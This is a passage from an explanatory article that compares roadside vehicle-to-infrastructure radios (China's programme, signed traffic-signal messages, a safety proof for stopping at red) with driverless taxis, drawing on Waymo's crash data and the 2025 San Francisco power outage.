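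China's much larger "vehicle-road-cloud" programme puts sensors and radios at junctions, combines their data on central computers and sends the results to cars. Caixin Global (2024) reports that the government chose 20 pilot cities in 2024 and wanted a unified framework by 2026. Nanjing planned to upgrade 3,700 junctions by 2026, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2024).

TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) counts more than 11,000 roadside units in China, but only around 4% of vehicles had the equipment to receive their messages in 2025. The firm expects this share to reach about 25% by 2030 if government mandates push carmakers to install the equipment. All About Industries' *China* reports that high initial costs deter carmakers, who find it easier to develop systems that work from the car alone. Participants at a forum in April 2026 still listed standards, rights to use the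 roads and data sharing among the bottlenecks, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026).

### What a traffic light transmits

The Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that a Chinese draft standard treats traffic-signal information as one of ten uses ready for wide adoption. This information is also the simplest example of a vehicle-to-infrastructure signal. A traffic-light controller already records which lamps it is switching on, so a roadside radio can transmit that record and cars don't have to find the lamps with a camera. SAE J2735, an American standard, defines two messages for this.

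A *junction map* gives the junction's number and location and describes each lane as a chain of points along its centre line. It lists each lane's permitted movements, such as a left turn into lane 9, and the number of the signal group that controls each movement. The map rarely changes, so the radio typically sends it only once a second.

A *signal message*, typically sent ten times a second, gives the state of every signal group and when that state will end. Many lights adjust their timing in response to traffic or pedestrian buttons, so the message can give an earliest and a latest end time instead of an exact one.

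The radio also attaches a digital signature, a number it calculates from the message and a secret key. A car can check the signature with the matching public key but can't use that key to create a signature. A certificate from an authority the car trusts confirms who owns the key and which kinds of message the owner may send.

Suppose a car in lane 3 is about to turn left. Its program checks the signature and age of each message, then uses satellite positioning to locate the car on the map. The map shows that signal group 5 controls the left turn. The program learns from the signal message that group 5 will stay red for at least 12 seconds, so it doesn't need a definition of a red lamp in terms of pixels. The car is 60 metres from the stop line at 50 km/h and would arrive in about 4 seconds, so it slows down.

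### Proving that a car stops at red

"Do not enter the junction while the message gives red for your movement" refers only to quantities inside the machine. An engineer can therefore try to prove that a program obeys it. The complication is that a car can't stop instantly, so the program has to make sure that at least one of two conditions holds at every moment:

d ≥ vτ + v²/(2b) + ε, so the car can still stop, or

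d + ε ≤ v(T − δ), so it will cross the line before the light turns red.

Here d is the calculated distance to the stop line, v is the speed, τ is the reaction time and b is the braking rate. ε is the largest possible position error, T is the guaranteed minimum time to red given in the message, and δ is the greatest possible age of the message.

For example, a car may travel at 14 metres per second, react in half a second and brake at 4 metres per second squared. Its position is accurate to within 1.5 metres, the signal's message may be 0.1 seconds old, and the yellow light lasts 3 seconds. When the light turns yellow, the car can stop if it is at least 33 metres away, and it can cross in time if it is at most 39 metres away and nothing ahead slows it. These ranges overlap, so a car with a clear path has a lawful option at any distance.

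If the position error grows to 5 metres, the car is guaranteed to stop only from 36.5 metres or more, and to cross in time only from 35.6 metres or less. Between those distances neither is guaranteed, so the proof no longer holds, even though the program is the same. Engineers could restore the proof by lowering the speed or lengthening the yellow light.

Several other problems lie outside the proof:

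| Problem | What can happen | Possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Stale message | The radio keeps repeating an old state after the lamps have changed | Reject messages whose signed time is too old |
| Missing message | The car can't distinguish a dead radio from a junction that never had one | Store a list of equipped junctions, as trains do with beacons |
| Position error | The car places itself in the next lane and follows that lane's green arrow | Obey the strictest signal among all lanes it might be in |
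| Failed light | The lamps are dark or differ from the message, and other drivers act on what they see | Monitor the current to the lamps, not just the controller's commands |
| Road users without radios | A child crosses, or another car runs the red, while the message gives green | Use the car's own sensors |

The last problem matters most, because a green light doesn't mean the junction is clear. Red-light running kills about 1,100 people a year in the United States, less than 3% of all road deaths. Even if a system guaranteed safety at every traffic light, the car would need other abilities to prevent the remaining deaths.

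### Forged marks and signed messages

Anyone with a printer can copy a tag, a barcode or a speed sign, and a machine will accept the copy. Some printed codes, such as those on tickets, include a digital signature that stops people from inventing new contents, but a photocopy has the same signature as the original. A machine also can't tell from the printing alone whether a code is in the right place or was put there today.

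The signature on a radio message can cover the time and the junction's identity. If someone records a green message and retransmits it, a car that checks the time will reject it once it is a few moments old, and a car at another junction will reject it immediately. If the attacker changes the time, the signature no longer matches. Calculating a new signature without the secret key would take roughly 2¹²⁸ steps with the usual method, far beyond any existing computer.

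Signing identifies the sender but doesn't show that the message is true. If a faulty or hacked controller wrongly reports green, the roadside radio will still sign the message. A thief with a stolen key can sign any message until the authority cancels the certificate and cars learn of the cancellation. An attacker can also jam the radio, or imitate the satellite signals that give the car its time and position. In 2018 Qi Alfred Chen and colleagues at the University of Michigan simulated traffic lights that adjust to position reports from cars. In their simulation, a single car with genuine credentials could cause severe congestion by reporting a false position.

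The security keys for vehicle radios need ongoing management. According to Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, China published a standard in November 2026 on managing security certificates for these radios, and it takes effect in February 2027. Lane paint needs no certificates, though it does have to be renewed.

### What the pilots measured

The best-known American pilots involved few vehicles, about 2,800 in Ann Arbor from 2012 and about 3,000 in New York some years later. They recorded many warnings and how drivers responded, but fleets of that size have too few crashes to reveal a moderate benefit. If 3,000 vehicles have 100 crashes a year, a 10% reduction means ten fewer, which is no more than the usual variation between years. In New York, tall buildings also made satellite positions less accurate. This error invalidates the proof above, and it occurs in the kind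 of place that has the most traffic lights.

Reductions in delay are easier to measure, particularly for buses. Since 2017, late buses on Redwood Road in Salt Lake City have used radios to request a longer green light, and Utah's transport department reported better timekeeping. A bus operator can equip every vehicle on a route and benefit immediately, even if no other vehicle has a radio. Rouen's painted guide lines work for a similar reason.

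The cost of equipping a junction depends heavily on what is already there. In 2014 AASHTO, the association of American state highway departments, estimated an average of about $51,600 per site. This included $30,800 for the data link to the traffic centre, more than the radio and its installation. Upkeep would add $2,000 to $3,000 a year. The United States has roughly 300,000 sets of traffic lights, so equipping them all at that price would cost about $15 billion, plus $600 million to $900 million a year for upkeep.

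Equipment can also become obsolete before it wears out. Magnets from 1997 would still work, but the radios from the early pilots became obsolete in 2020, when US regulators gave more than half of the radio band for vehicles to Wi-Fi and chose a different radio technology for the rest.

Yicai Global's *China Is Working on Vehicle-Road-Cloud Integration Plan Likely to Cost USD376 Billion* gives an industry estimate of 2.7 trillion yuan for the plan, which has a long-term aim of equipping more than 5.4 million kilometres of road. If the estimate covers all of that road, the cost is about $70,000 per kilometre, ten times the figure in Chan and Tan's budget for magnets, though for much more capable equipment.

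### Driverless taxis on ordinary streets

The strongest argument against this expense is that driverless taxis already work without special roads. Their operators consider a car unfinished if it needs one. Waymo, the largest American operator, says it develops its system "for the world as it is, including when infrastructure fails". On this view, a car has to handle children, fallen branches and broken lights anyway, and one that can do so doesn't need a radio message to recognise a red light.

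The crash record supports this view. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. The company compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Crash outcome | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% |
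| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury reported | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |

The last row weakens the case for signal messages. They should help prevent crashes at junctions, but Waymo has avoided most of those crashes without them.

The human figures come from police crash reports and mileage estimates for the same areas. They include only passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo's figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault. The company raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the 32% that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The figures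 for serious injuries have no such adjustment, so if any of those human crashes went unreported, Waymo's actual advantage would be larger than the figures show.

Three serious crashes is a small count. If the human figure is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. The distance is still too short to say much about deaths alone, since human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles at the average American rate. Waymo made the comparison itself and says no perfect one exists, but it publishes the crash identifiers so that others can repeat the work. There is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in these areas.

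### When the lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote workers to confirm their decisions, and that day too many requests arrived at once. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the backlog left some of them waiting and added to the congestion.

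*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars in the affected area had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. The cars drove on after 96% of these, which leaves about 64 that may have needed someone to retrieve the car. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire, and a public transport vehicle waited 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stoppages as vehicles.

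The crash table omits these stoppages because a car that stands still in front of an ambulance hasn't crashed. Unlike human drivers, who make their mistakes separately, these cars shared one program and one pool of remote workers, so the same unusual condition affected hundreds of them at once. Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to sort out if the company treats each car as independent.

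Roadside radios might not have helped the cars, because a radio on a traffic light loses power when the light does, unless it has a battery. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, so a central warning might not have reached every car. Waymo nevertheless responded by giving its cars more information about regional outages, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. Although Waymo designs for unmodified roads, it still found it useful to tell its cars something about the infrastructure that they could not work out from one junction.

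### Where the two sides differ

Roadside radios and driverless taxis both have gaps in coverage. If half of a country's traffic lights and a quarter of its cars had radios, and the two were spread independently, a signal message would help only one in eight of the cars passing through a light. Driverless taxis run only in selected, mapped parts of a few cities. They can expand without digging up the road, but a small town may wait as long for a taxi service as for a roadside radio.

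The public, including people who don't own a connected car, pays for most roadside equipment. An operator pays for the sensors on its own taxis, but San Francisco's firefighters had to move some taxis during the power cut, at the city's expense. The city's transport agency now wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size.

Supporters and critics disagree more deeply about traffic that mixes equipped and unequipped cars. Radio works best when every car has it, and even if a quarter of cars were equipped, only one pair in sixteen could exchange messages directly. Supporters can answer that a roadside sensor also detects unequipped cars and can warn the equipped ones, as on the Shin-Tomei Expressway. But the warning is only as reliable as the sensor's detection, which digitally signing the message does not improve.

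A carmaker may pursue more than one approach. In October 2026, Toyota joined Nissan and Subaru in demonstrating systems that combine onboard sensors with communications and cloud data, according to Chiang's *Japan's automakers turn to vehicle-road coordination to advance autonomous driving* (2026). Two weeks later, Toyota announced that it would run driverless taxis with Waymo in 2027, according to News On Japan's *Toyota to Launch Self-Driving Taxis in 2027*.

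The hardest disagreement is whether a good enough driving record can replace a specification. For the ordinary risk of injury on the streets where Waymo drives, the record is more useful because it includes every cause of a crash, while the red-light proof covers only one. But the record describes past software and conditions. Waymo updates its program, moves to new cities and meets rare events that 271 million miles of driving reveal little about. The red-light proof remains valid after such changes if its assumptions still hold and engineers repeat it for the new program.

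A car could use both, reading the lamps with its cameras and checking them against the signed radio message. Its designers would have to decide what it should do when the two disagree. If it always stopped, a power cut that disabled half of a city's signal radios could leave cars stationary across the city again.
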